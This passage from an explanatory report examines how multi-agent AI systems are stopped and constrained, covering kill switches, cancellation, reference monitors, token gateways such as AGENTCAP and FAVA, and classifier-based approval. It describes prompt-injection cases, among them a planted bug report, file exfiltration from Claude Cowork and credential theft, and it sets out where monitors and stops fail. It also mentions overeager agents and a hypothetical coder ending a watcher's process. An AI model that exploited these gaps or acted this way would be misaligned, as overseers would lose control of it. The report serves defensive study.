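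The demonstration also lets the agent continue if the flag is missing, so a fault that deleted the flag would disable the switch. The post recommends that real systems "fail closed", meaning that the agent stops whenever the harness cannot confirm that it may continue.

### OpenAI's central stop

OpenAI applies the fail-closed default to its research. The company's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI included this stop in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 2026 account of safeguards from training to release.

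A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the procedure:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in a job. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has marked the job as ended, the software refuses.

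The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check. The cache reuses recent answers, so a job can keep running for a while on an outdated approval. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and aims for an immediate stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

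If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. An attacker who disables it can therefore stop OpenAI's research but gains nothing else. Most research jobs can probably wait, but the same default could do harm if it stopped a team halfway through updating ten servers. As of November, the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to others. OpenAI's public products use separate shutdown procedures.

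A lot can happen in 35 seconds if many agents are running. Suppose a job has 1,000 agents and each makes one tool call every 10 seconds:

1,000 × 35/10 = 3,500 calls

This is the worst case. If the agents' cached permissions expired at times spread evenly over the 35 seconds, the average agent would continue for 17.5 seconds and the total would be about 1,750 calls. At the same rate, the agents could have made 900,000 calls in the two and a half hours in September.

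The harm depends more on what the calls do than on how many there are. Another 3,500 file reads may be harmless, but if 1% of the calls send emails to customers, 35 emails could go out after the order to stop. The designers could make the email tool skip the cache and check for a stop order on every call. In this example, that would add one direct check per second, compared with 100 if every tool did it.

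### What keeps running

Once the model's output stops, no agent can decide on another action, but tool calls already in progress can finish without the model. The stop is complete only when nothing the program started can still act. If a program makes 100 calls per second and each takes 6 seconds, about 600 are in progress at any moment.

| What continues | Why it does not need the stopped model | What a complete stop has to do |
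|---|---|---|
| Running processes | The operating system runs them | Bring them to a safe point or terminate them, along with any programs they started |
| Scheduled jobs | A timer starts them, perhaps on another machine | Delete or suspend the schedule |
| Queued calls | Another service holds them and carries them out in turn | Freeze or empty the queue |
| Agents using another model provider | Their output comes from elsewhere | Halt each through its own harness |
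| Agents run by other organisations | They run on their owners' models and machines | Ask the owner to cancel the work |

Consider an emergency stop in the team of five. The deployer has updated four of ten servers, another release is waiting in a queue, and a third is scheduled for 2 a.m. The designers have also let the lead send release notes to another company's translation agent. The harness could proceed as follows:

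1. Refuse all new model requests, tool calls and agents.
2. Freeze the queue and suspend the 2 a.m. job.
3. Let the current release reach a safe point, or restore the old version on the four servers.
4. Withdraw the team's credentials.
5. Ask the other company to cancel the translation.
6. Check the servers, processes and schedules, and list everything whose outcome is still unknown.

If the harness withdrew the release credential first, it could leave some servers on the old version and others on the new one. But if the release is itself the attack, waiting for a safe point gives the attacker more time. The release tool should therefore have a separate, tested procedure that restores the old version without a decision from an agent. The watcher should keep its read-only access to the logs until the final check, unless it is also under suspicion.

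The harness can stop only what it tracks. An agent with a shell can start a background process or schedule a job that the harness does not track, much as a subordinate agent in Cai and colleagues' tests set a program to start at every login. Running each agent in a disposable virtual machine helps, because shutting down the machine ends all its processes and timers at once. The shutdown does not affect anything the agent set up elsewhere, such as the accounts that agents opened during the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

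### Asking another organisation's agent to stop

The harness can ask the translation agent to stop by sending an A2A cancel request with the ID of one task. The other company's server tries to cancel the task and returns the task's updated state. It returns an error if the task is already over or it cannot find the task. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* warns that "success is not guaranteed", partly because an agent may not support cancellation at every stage of its work.

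The protocol lets agents work together without seeing each other's internal state, memory or tools. This protects each company's secrets, but the harness therefore cannot look inside the other system to confirm that work has stopped. The cancel operation also does not set a deadline, undo what the agent has already done, or require the agent to cancel work it has passed to a third company.

An agent may answer a simple request with a direct message instead of creating a task, which leaves the harness with no task ID to put in a cancel request. When tasks do exist, the harness can request a list of them from the server, with up to 50 tasks per page by default and a maximum of 100. To stop 1,000 tasks at one company, it would have to read at least ten pages and send 1,000 cancel requests.

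Cancellation is similarly limited in products that use A2A. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the cancel call in one of its services, states that the caller should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation, but this does not prove that the work has ended. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* describes cancellation as "cooperative", so it depends on the agent's software to comply. The command's timeout ends the caller's wait for an answer, not the agent's work.

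According to Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, callers with limited credentials can cancel only their own runs, and they need permission to run agents to do so. This prevents one customer from stopping another's work. But the same rule could block an emergency stop issued under a different identity from that of the agent that started the task, so the stop needs either that agent's identity or a broader right. Agno does not support cancellation for remote agents, which the harness is least able to stop by other means.

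A reply of "canceled" from an outside agent is better evidence that it has stopped than silence is, but the harness should still check the results where it can. If the agent is only translating a text, the worst outcome of a failed stop is probably a wasted fee. If it can make payments or publish software, designers should assume that a stop may fail and limit the agent's access before the work starts.

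### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to stop certain AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

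The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it to put in place, or do both. In every case, people must have the power to halt the system, so a watcher agent or an automatic limit can supplement the stop button but would not satisfy this requirement alone. The overseers must also be able to monitor the system for malfunctions and stay aware that they may trust its output too much. Otherwise, they may not know when to press the button.

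Article 14 sets no maximum delay for a stop. Stopping within 35 seconds might be quick enough for a system that ranks job applications but would be far too slow for one that controls moving equipment. The article also does not define a safe state or mention queued calls or agents run by other organisations. A button that stopped only the model would be hard to defend if the rest of the system could keep causing harm.

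These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the areas listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
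| Systems built into regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the Annex III areas. The team of five would not be high-risk merely because it writes software, but a similar team that screened job applicants probably would be.

Suppose the team has rejected half of the applicants when a recruiter notices a mistake and presses the stop button. If the button stops only the model, rejection letters already in the mail queue will still go out. A safe halt would hold those letters and mark the remaining applications as undecided. For letters already sent, the recruiter needs the power to override or reverse the system's output, which Article 14 also requires.

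## How the constraints are enforced at runtime

A limit on an agent holds only if some piece of software stops the agent from exceeding it. In 1972, James P. Anderson described what such software should be like in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. He called it a reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program with a list of permitted uses, and it has three properties:

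- It checks every attempt, so no route to the resource avoids it.
- The programs it checks cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to test and analyse completely.

An instruction in a prompt has none of these properties. The model may overlook it, planted text can change how the model applies it, and nobody can fully analyse a large language model.

Ordinary software can also lack these properties. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in Claude Code that violated the first property. In the simplest case, a project's settings file could define a hook (a command that runs automatically), and Claude Code read the file before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker's command could run before any check. The third property also mattered, since widely used isolation software held up in Anthropic's products while a proxy the company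 wrote itself failed.

### One call through five layers

In the team of five, the coder may edit files, run tests and message the lead. Suppose an instruction planted in a bug report gets it to write a test that sends the production service a request to release version 4.3 and ends the watcher's process. When the coder calls its test tool, five layers could intervene.

**The prompt** tells the coder to leave releases to the deployer. The model can see the bug report and may recognise the planted instruction. In one prompt-injection benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. This layer is much weaker when the user passes on the attack. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt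 mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

**The harness** receives the tool's name, the arguments, the coder's role and the history of the run. The coder's role includes running tests, so the harness accepts the call. It would have rejected a direct call to the release tool or a message to the deployer. It could also inspect the test file first, but inspection may not reveal what the program will do when it runs. This layer cannot check what a permitted program does after it starts.

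**A gateway** is a separate program between the agents and the services they use. The call to run the tests doesn't pass through the gateway, because the tests run on the coder's own machine. The test's request to the production service does pass through it, provided the network offers no other route. The gateway can identify the caller, the destination and the request, and it can refuse the request because the coder has no right to release anything. It cannot detect that the test is also ending the watcher's process.

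A proxy that checks only a request's destination can let stolen data through. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, needed access to Anthropic's servers. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, which the proxy allowed because the address was on its approved list. The proxy now rejects any request to those servers that lacks the session's own token. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means granting access to every function available through it.

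**Credentials** are the last check on the release. The production service checks whether the token sent with a request covers the action. The coder has no release token, so the release fails even if every earlier layer failed to block it. But the service would accept a valid token that the test found in a forgotten configuration file. Credentials also can't block actions that don't require them, such as ending a process on the same machine.

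**The operating-system sandbox** works at the level of files, processes and network connections. It can stop the attack on the watcher if the tests run in their own virtual machine. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with its own process table, the operating system's list of running programs. Programs outside the virtual machine are not on that list, so code inside cannot end them.

A sandbox does not check whether a permitted action is sensible. If the coder may change the login module, the sandbox allows harmful changes as well as good ones. It can also hide the agent's activity from those who need to monitor it. Companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

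### Which permissions each layer can enforce

The table applies the layers to all four kinds of permission.

| Layer | Tools | Messages | Creation | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asks the model to comply | Asks the model to comply | Asks the model to comply | Asks the model to comply |
| Harness | Refuses calls by tool, argument or order | Refuses to deliver a message | Refuses to start an agent and counts those running | Checks who ordered a halt and carries it out |
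| Gateway | Refuses calls to outside tools | Refuses messages that pass through it | Refuses model access to an unregistered agent | Cuts off the target's model access |
| Credentials | Limit what an outside service accepts | Limit who can write to a shared service | Limit access to a service that starts agents | Removing them ends access but not the process |
| Sandbox | Limits files, programs and connections | Blocks shared files and direct connections | Limits processes but cannot tell which are agents | Protects other agents' processes and can end its own |

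Layers along one route reinforce each other, because an action has to pass all of them. A layer on one route has no effect on another. The harness may check every halt order against H, the list of agents that each agent may halt, but the agents that a can actually halt are

H(a) ∪ {b : a program that a can run is able to end b's process}

A rule against killing the watcher is effective only if the sandbox prevents the coder's shell, and any tests the coder writes, from reaching the watcher's process.

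A coder with a shell could also create an agent that the harness has never registered by starting a script that calls a model in a loop. The sandbox would treat the script like any other program. A gateway can prevent this if it is the only route to any model and accepts requests only from registered agents.

Such a gateway can also halt agents. *Multi-Agent OpenClaw Architecture with a Kill Switch* (Maniak, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinator starts specialist agents as needed. Every model request and MCP tool call passes through one gateway. Closing the gateway prevents all the agents from deciding on another action, but shell commands that are already running continue.

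### AGENTCAP's tokens

A gateway needs a way to check whether a call is permitted. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a short-lived signed token for each approved request and checks the token just before the call reaches the tool. Ordinary software therefore controls whether the action the model chose can run.

A wrapper around the agent's tools sends each proposed call to a policy engine. The engine works through seven conditions and refuses the call at the first one that fails:

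1. The system has not already confined the agent for suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool is in the catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments do not come solely from untrusted text.
4. The purpose that the agent declares is on the tool's list of permitted purposes.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds a valid token for each prerequisite.
7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading private data and sending messages outside.

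If all seven hold, the engine signs a token with 13 fields:

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

The fields j, u and s identify the token, the agent and the session. The token permits an action a on a resource r for a declared purpose i, up to b times between times q and e. The other fields record the trust score θ when the token was issued, the prerequisites P, the groups G used to check for forbidden combinations, and the log entry ρ containing the reasons for the decision.

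A separate gateway then checks the token's signature, expiry time and remaining budget, and whether anyone has revoked it. It also confirms that the right agent is presenting the token for the right action and resource. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The recipient must be supported by the user's request or another trusted source, so an account number that appears only in a planted transaction record does not qualify.

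The declared purpose offers limited protection because the model supplies it, and a deceived model can label the attacker's payment "pay bill". The condition only prevents the agent from using a token for a purpose other than the one it was issued for.

Despite their name, the prerequisites also do not ensure that an agent completes one action before taking another. Sending money requires a token for checking the balance, but the agent can hold that token without having checked the balance. If the deployer's policy listed "run tests" as a prerequisite for a release, a valid token for running tests would satisfy it even if the tests had failed.

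**Delegation.** A parent agent can pass a token to a child in the same session if the policy allows it. With primes for the child's values and d for the number of further delegations allowed, the child's token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

A child token has the same action and resource as its parent, at most as many calls and as much time, and fewer further delegations. This implements the subset rule for single tokens. But the inequality for the budget b compares each child only with its parent, so it does not stop a parent from multiplying its budget by giving the full amount to each of several children.

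Messages do not transfer authority, so an order from the lead does not give the coder a release token. But AGENTCAP can still issue a token to a confused deputy, such as a deployer following a deceived lead's orders, unless the policy also checks where the version number came from.

Every agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 by default. A refused or suspicious call multiplies the score by 0.7, while a normal call raises it by 1% of the difference between the score and 1. Three refused or suspicious calls in a row reduce the score from the default to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its write permissions after the second call and all its permissions after the third.

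Some actions become unavailable sooner. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so one refusal is enough to block payments. At the default recovery rate, the agent then needs 79 normal results in a row to regain the permission:

1 − 0.44 × 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.801

This limits an attacker who is probing for a gap, but it also lets attackers disable an agent. Planted text that gets the agent to request three forbidden actions is enough to confine it. In the 23 settings Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried, the agent lost all its permissions after one to ten bad results. The one legitimate request in each trial still went through, but one request per trial is too few to show how often honest mistakes would confine an agent.

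### What AGENTCAP blocked

The researchers tested AGENTCAP on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Model | Without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% |

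Three kinds of attack still succeeded against GPT-4o. The first aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls does not cover. The second changed an argument that the policy had not marked as sensitive, and the third used a sensitive value from a source that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The last two exploit gaps in the policy, so better rules in the same gateway could stop them.

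Some attacks got past the policies with GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 faced the same policies, so its result of zero does not show that the policies had no gaps. GPT-5.4 probably did not attempt the actions that they would have missed.

The policies were also close to a best case, because the researchers wrote them from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, and an operator rarely has a full list of tasks in advance. They wrote one policy for each of AgentDojo's four areas, such as banking and travel, fixed the policies before the tests, and included no rules against particular attack texts. Each result comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the defence. AGENTCAP also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack (see the section on costs).

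Smaller experiments tested parts of AGENTCAP's design. In one, limits on time and number of calls, without the other checks, let eight calls through before the call budget ran out. These limits restrict how often an agent can do harm, but they cannot distinguish the attacker's calls from the user's. In the same scenario, AGENTCAP completed the legitimate work and blocked all three malicious calls. In other experiments, it rejected nine attempts to widen delegated permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session.

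A policy may contain mistakes that no runtime check will reveal. AGENTCAP includes a program that examines every pair of permissions beforehand. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions (28 pairs), the program found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the prerequisite for deletion conflicted with another rule.

### FAVA: permissions that follow the facts

An action that is safe at the start of a task may be dangerous later. For example, the coder can safely send a report over the network until it has read a file of passwords. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to allow each action with an outside effect just before it happens, based on everything the agent has done so far.

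One study examined the instruction files that public software projects write for programming agents to see what rules developers want. In 90% of the projects, the files contained rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests. More than 40% contained nested conditions, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official service. A fixed list of permitted tools cannot express either kind of rule.

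FAVA works in four steps:

1. An LLM turns the task into a structured record of its purpose, the data involved, the actions, the obligations and the permitted destinations. Each entry points to the text or event that supports it.
2. Ordinary software converts the record into a graph. The nodes are sources, tools and destinations, and the edges show how data moves and which events came first.
3. A solver checks whether the next action can satisfy all the rules.
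4. A gateway carries out the decision. If the solver finds a violation, it reports the path that caused it.

Suppose the coder reads a password file and then tries to send a report. Let H[v, secret] mean that secret data has reached step v, and A[v, net:send] that step v has permission to send over the network. The rule is

∀v ¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, net:send])

After the coder reads the file, FAVA adds the file to the graph and the "secret" label follows the data into the report, so the solver refuses a send that it could have permitted before. The model cannot remove the label by summarizing the data. Only a transformation that the policy lists as trusted, such as a program that removes passwords, can remove it.

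Rules about order use facts in the opposite way. A commit, which records a code change, might depend on an earlier observation that the tests passed:

A[v, commit] ⇒ Seen(tests passed, v)

FAVA never deletes an observation, so an action the solver has rejected stays rejected when more secret data appears. Zhang and colleagues prove this for their model. However, facts that permit an action also persist. If the coder changes a file after the tests pass, "tests passed" remains in the graph and the rule as written still allows the commit. To prevent this, the designers would have to record which version passed.

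FAVA's guarantee depends on much the same conditions as a reference monitor's. Every action with an outside effect must pass through the gateway, and the software that carries it out must do no more than the permission allows. The guarantee applies only after the facts are in the graph, so it does not cover an LLM that misreads the task. FAVA also treats a shell command as a single action and does not track the system calls inside it, so the coder's malicious test would be a hard case for FAVA too.

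On 801 test cases, FAVA made the right decision 90.5% of the time. The average conceals a large difference between the four test sets:

| Test set | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases allowed | Right decisions | If it had blocked everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
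| ActPlane, recorded actions | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |

A program that blocked everything would have matched FAVA on OpenAgentSafety and beaten it on OctoBench. The main reason is probably that the gateway is designed to refuse, without asking a person, any task the first step has marked as sensitive or ambiguous, even if the solver finds no violation. FAVA did much better on the ActPlane cases, where the relevant events and data flows were clearer. The results support checking a well-described sequence of actions against exact rules, but they don't show that FAVA can work out from an ordinary written task what an agent should be allowed to do.

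### Taking a permission back

FAVA can refuse an action because of something the agent has just done. An operator may also need to withdraw a permission for other reasons, such as a stolen token or a change of plan. How quickly the withdrawal takes effect depends on how the gateway checks tokens.

A signature lets a gateway verify a token without contacting whoever issued it. This is fast and works when the issuer is offline, but the signature stays valid after the operator changes their mind. The gateway also needs a current list of revoked tokens. If it saves time by reusing recent answers, an old approval can outlive the revocation. The longest delay before the gateway refuses new calls is

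min(remaining lifetime of the token, maximum age of a cached answer)

The table applies this to an agent that makes a call every 10 seconds, assuming the issuer has also stopped renewing the agent's tokens. Otherwise, a short lifetime wouldn't help, because the agent could replace each token as it expired.

| Check | Token lifetime | Longest delay | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | 1 hour | 1 hour | Up to 360 |
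| Signature and expiry only | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Up to 3 |
| Revocation list, answers cached for 35 seconds | 1 hour | 35 seconds | Up to 4 |
| Revocation list on every call | 1 hour | None | 0 |

OpenAI's central stop has a cache of this kind, so a job can continue for up to 35 seconds. AGENTCAP checks for revocation on every call rather than relying on an earlier check. The researchers measured a median time of about 80 microseconds to check a token, although a gateway that had to consult a distant server would take longer.

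None of these methods stops a call that is already under way, so a ten-minute release can continue long after its 30-second token has expired.

Revoking a parent agent's permission should also affect the subordinate agents it created. In AGENTCAP, the gateway checks every token in the chain of delegation, from the child's back to the one the policy engine issued, and the child's call fails if any of them has been revoked. However, AGENTCAP compares a child's limits with a snapshot of its parent's, so an operator who wants to narrow a permission for a parent and all its descendants has to revoke the old token and issue a narrower one. In OpenClaw, subordinates keep the permissions the sender had when they were created.

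**Separate identities.** An agent's access is easier to revoke if the agent does not use its user's login. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives each session a token with narrower permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's access. If the agent shared the user's login, revoking that login would lock the user out too, so people would have a reason to hesitate before stopping the agent.

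An agent keeps what it has already read or saved after its permissions are revoked. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads any instruction planted in its long-term memory or project files every time it starts. An operator who withdraws a token and issues a new one the next day may be giving it to an agent that is still following an attacker's instructions.

### Tightening access during a task

Revoking everything may be excessive when the evidence is weak. In October 2026, Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, announced controls from Microsoft that adapt an agent's protection as it works. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), they have three parts:

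- **Dynamic Permissions** ties access to the assignment and the time it needs. The agent cannot receive any authority that the employee responsible for it lacks.
- **Dynamic Agent Risk** continually assesses the agent from its activity and from signals about identities, data, devices, cloud services and networks.
- **Dynamic Conditional Access** uses the assessment to narrow the agent's access or require a person's approval.

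An agent can lose permission to change company data while keeping permission to read it. For example, if the coder had read a suspicious bug report, the system could block further edits while a person looked at the report, but let the coder continue to investigate the bug. At the highest levels of risk, the company can isolate or stop an agent.

The first restriction on a coder agent should depend on the suspected danger. Letting the agent keep read access is sensible if it might damage files, but not if it might leak them. For a possible leak, the first restriction should cover sending.

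A risk score also reacts to evidence, so it might not rise until after the first harmful action. AGENTCAP's trust score has the same limitation. Neither can replace a fixed rule about irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database.

These controls also have to cover every agent to meet the first requirement of a reference monitor. Microsoft is extending its discovery system to 60 types of agent that run on employees' own computers, including Claude Code and Codex. The system finds agents by observing their activity, so an agent may act before the employer knows it exists.

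### Enforced and prompted limits on 1,000 agents

Anthropic combined several of these layers when 1,000 agents reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Martin describes one lead agent and 999 helpers. They had to prove 60 statements, including the theorem itself, and took 28.7 hours.

Each agent had a shell and a file editor in a sandbox on its own virtual machine, with no internet access. Its only connection was to a gateway outside the sandboxes, which called the model and passed requests to a shared database and a shared store of proof files. A classifier model checked whether each shell command and file edit was acceptable before it ran. Another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

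| Limit | Enforced or prompted | How |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Enforced | The sandbox connects only to the gateway |
| No access to another agent's machine | Enforced | Each agent has its own virtual machine |
| No unacceptable commands or edits | Enforced, subject to the classifier's errors | The classifier checks each one before it runs |
| The lead divides and assigns the work | Prompted | The lead's instructions |
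| Helpers take work from the lead and ask it about unclear tasks | Prompted | The helpers' instructions |
| Agents claim tasks in the database | Neither | The agents organised this themselves |

The later review could not stop an action, but it could find a pattern that the classifier missed because each command looked harmless by itself.

The separate machines made a rule against killing other agents much easier to enforce, because an agent's shell could not reach another agent's processes. They also prevented an agent from halting others by using up shared memory. When Anthropic tried running 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

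The harness code ran inside each sandbox, where an agent might have been able to alter it through the shell. The gateway ran outside the sandboxes, so it could keep enforcing the network limit even if an agent had done so. Every request to the model passed through the gateway, so closing it would also have prevented all 1,000 agents from choosing further actions.

Messages were less restricted. The sandboxes could not stop a mistaken or planted note from spreading through the database, because the agents were meant to use that connection.

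The hierarchy was set out in instructions describing each agent's job. A helper that ignored the lead and worked on another statement would have broken its instructions, but not necessarily any enforced rule. That risk was reasonable for this task because software checked each proof and a misdirected helper wasted only computing time. If the helpers could release software or make payments, the harness would also have to check that each action belonged to the helper's assignment.

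## What the constraints cost

Checking a permission takes a computer almost no time. AGENTCAP reports less than 0.2 milliseconds for every step it timed. The larger burdens are the attention required from people who approve actions and the legitimate work that the limits prevent.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's agent could originally read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each request as the number grew. By August 2026 the approval rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Users also do object to larger proposals, rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval.

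About 62% of users had at some point turned off all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts. Claude Code's sandbox cut them by 84% by letting the agent write to its workspace without asking, with no network access by default. However, somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer do not work inside it.

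Even with an 84% cut, approving each request individually is impractical when a team has many agents. If 1,000 agents each sent one request an hour without the sandbox, a single person would receive about 17 a minute. With the sandbox, that person would still receive nearly 3 a minute.

Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Working this way saves attention only if they notice when the agent goes wrong, which Anthropic expects to become harder as people supervise several agents at once.

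### A classifier in the person's place

Auto mode replaces most approvals with checks by a second model, the classifier. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. The user's permission rules still apply first, except for rules so broad that they would allow almost any program to run. Claude Code then allows most file reads and most edits inside the project. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and network requests.

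The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. Anthropic accepts that, as a result, if the agent tries to delete a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's name in a query or invented it.

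Delegation needs extra checks because the lead's assignment takes the place of the user's message in a subordinate's context. A task that nobody requested would therefore look fully authorised. According to Anthropic, the classifier checks a subordinate's work at three points:

1. **Before the subordinate starts**, it reviews the task description and can block the delegation.
2. **While the subordinate works**, it reviews actions under the same rules as in the main session. Any approval mode in the subordinate's own definition has no effect.
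3. **When the subordinate finishes**, it reviews the work and the final report. If it finds a problem, the parent still receives the report, with a warning at the top.

Suppose a hostile web page causes the lead to create an agent that will release version 4.3. The first check is the best chance to stop this, because the classifier can still compare the assignment with the user's request. The last check can warn the lead about a compromised subordinate but cannot undo a release. The classifier also reviews each message to a running agent before Claude Code delivers it.

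### Errors in both directions

A classifier can block harmless actions or allow dangerous ones. The table combines Anthropic's original tests with those it published in August.

| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions by overeager agents | Allowed a dangerous action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed a dangerous action | 5.7% |
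| 1,053 dangerous commands in a study with paid testers (August) | Allowed a dangerous action | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company (August) | Allowed a dangerous action | 7%, down from 12% |

The first two rows reflect a deliberate trade-off between false alarms and misses. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, and alone it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first stage flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

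A false alarm rate of 0.4% adds up over a long task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 100 harmless actions is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

When Claude Code blocks an action, the only consequence is usually a retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

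The August figures do not include an updated false alarm rate. At Gusto, a payroll company, the classifier refused at least once in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, but that number includes both justified and mistaken refusals.

In the study with paid testers, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and knew they were being evaluated, so the 13.6% may not apply to engineers guarding their own production systems. The decline over a session is better evidence of fatigue, since all the testers worked under those conditions.

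Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This shows little about the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with all the checks switched off. The same test showed a clearer effect for the similar automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

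Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Together with the 39% rejection rate for plans, this advice suggests saving human attention for a few consequential decisions. In the team of five, the user could approve each release and leave file edits to the sandbox and the classifier.

### Legitimate work that the rules block

A rule that blocks attacks can also block the user's own task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that under attack, AGENTCAP changed the share of users' tasks that agents completed by at most 4.18 percentage points compared with unrestricted agents. The table shows the change in each setting.

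| Test | Model | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | +1.27 points | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | −0.64 points | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | −4.18 points | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | −3.04 points | −2.0 points |

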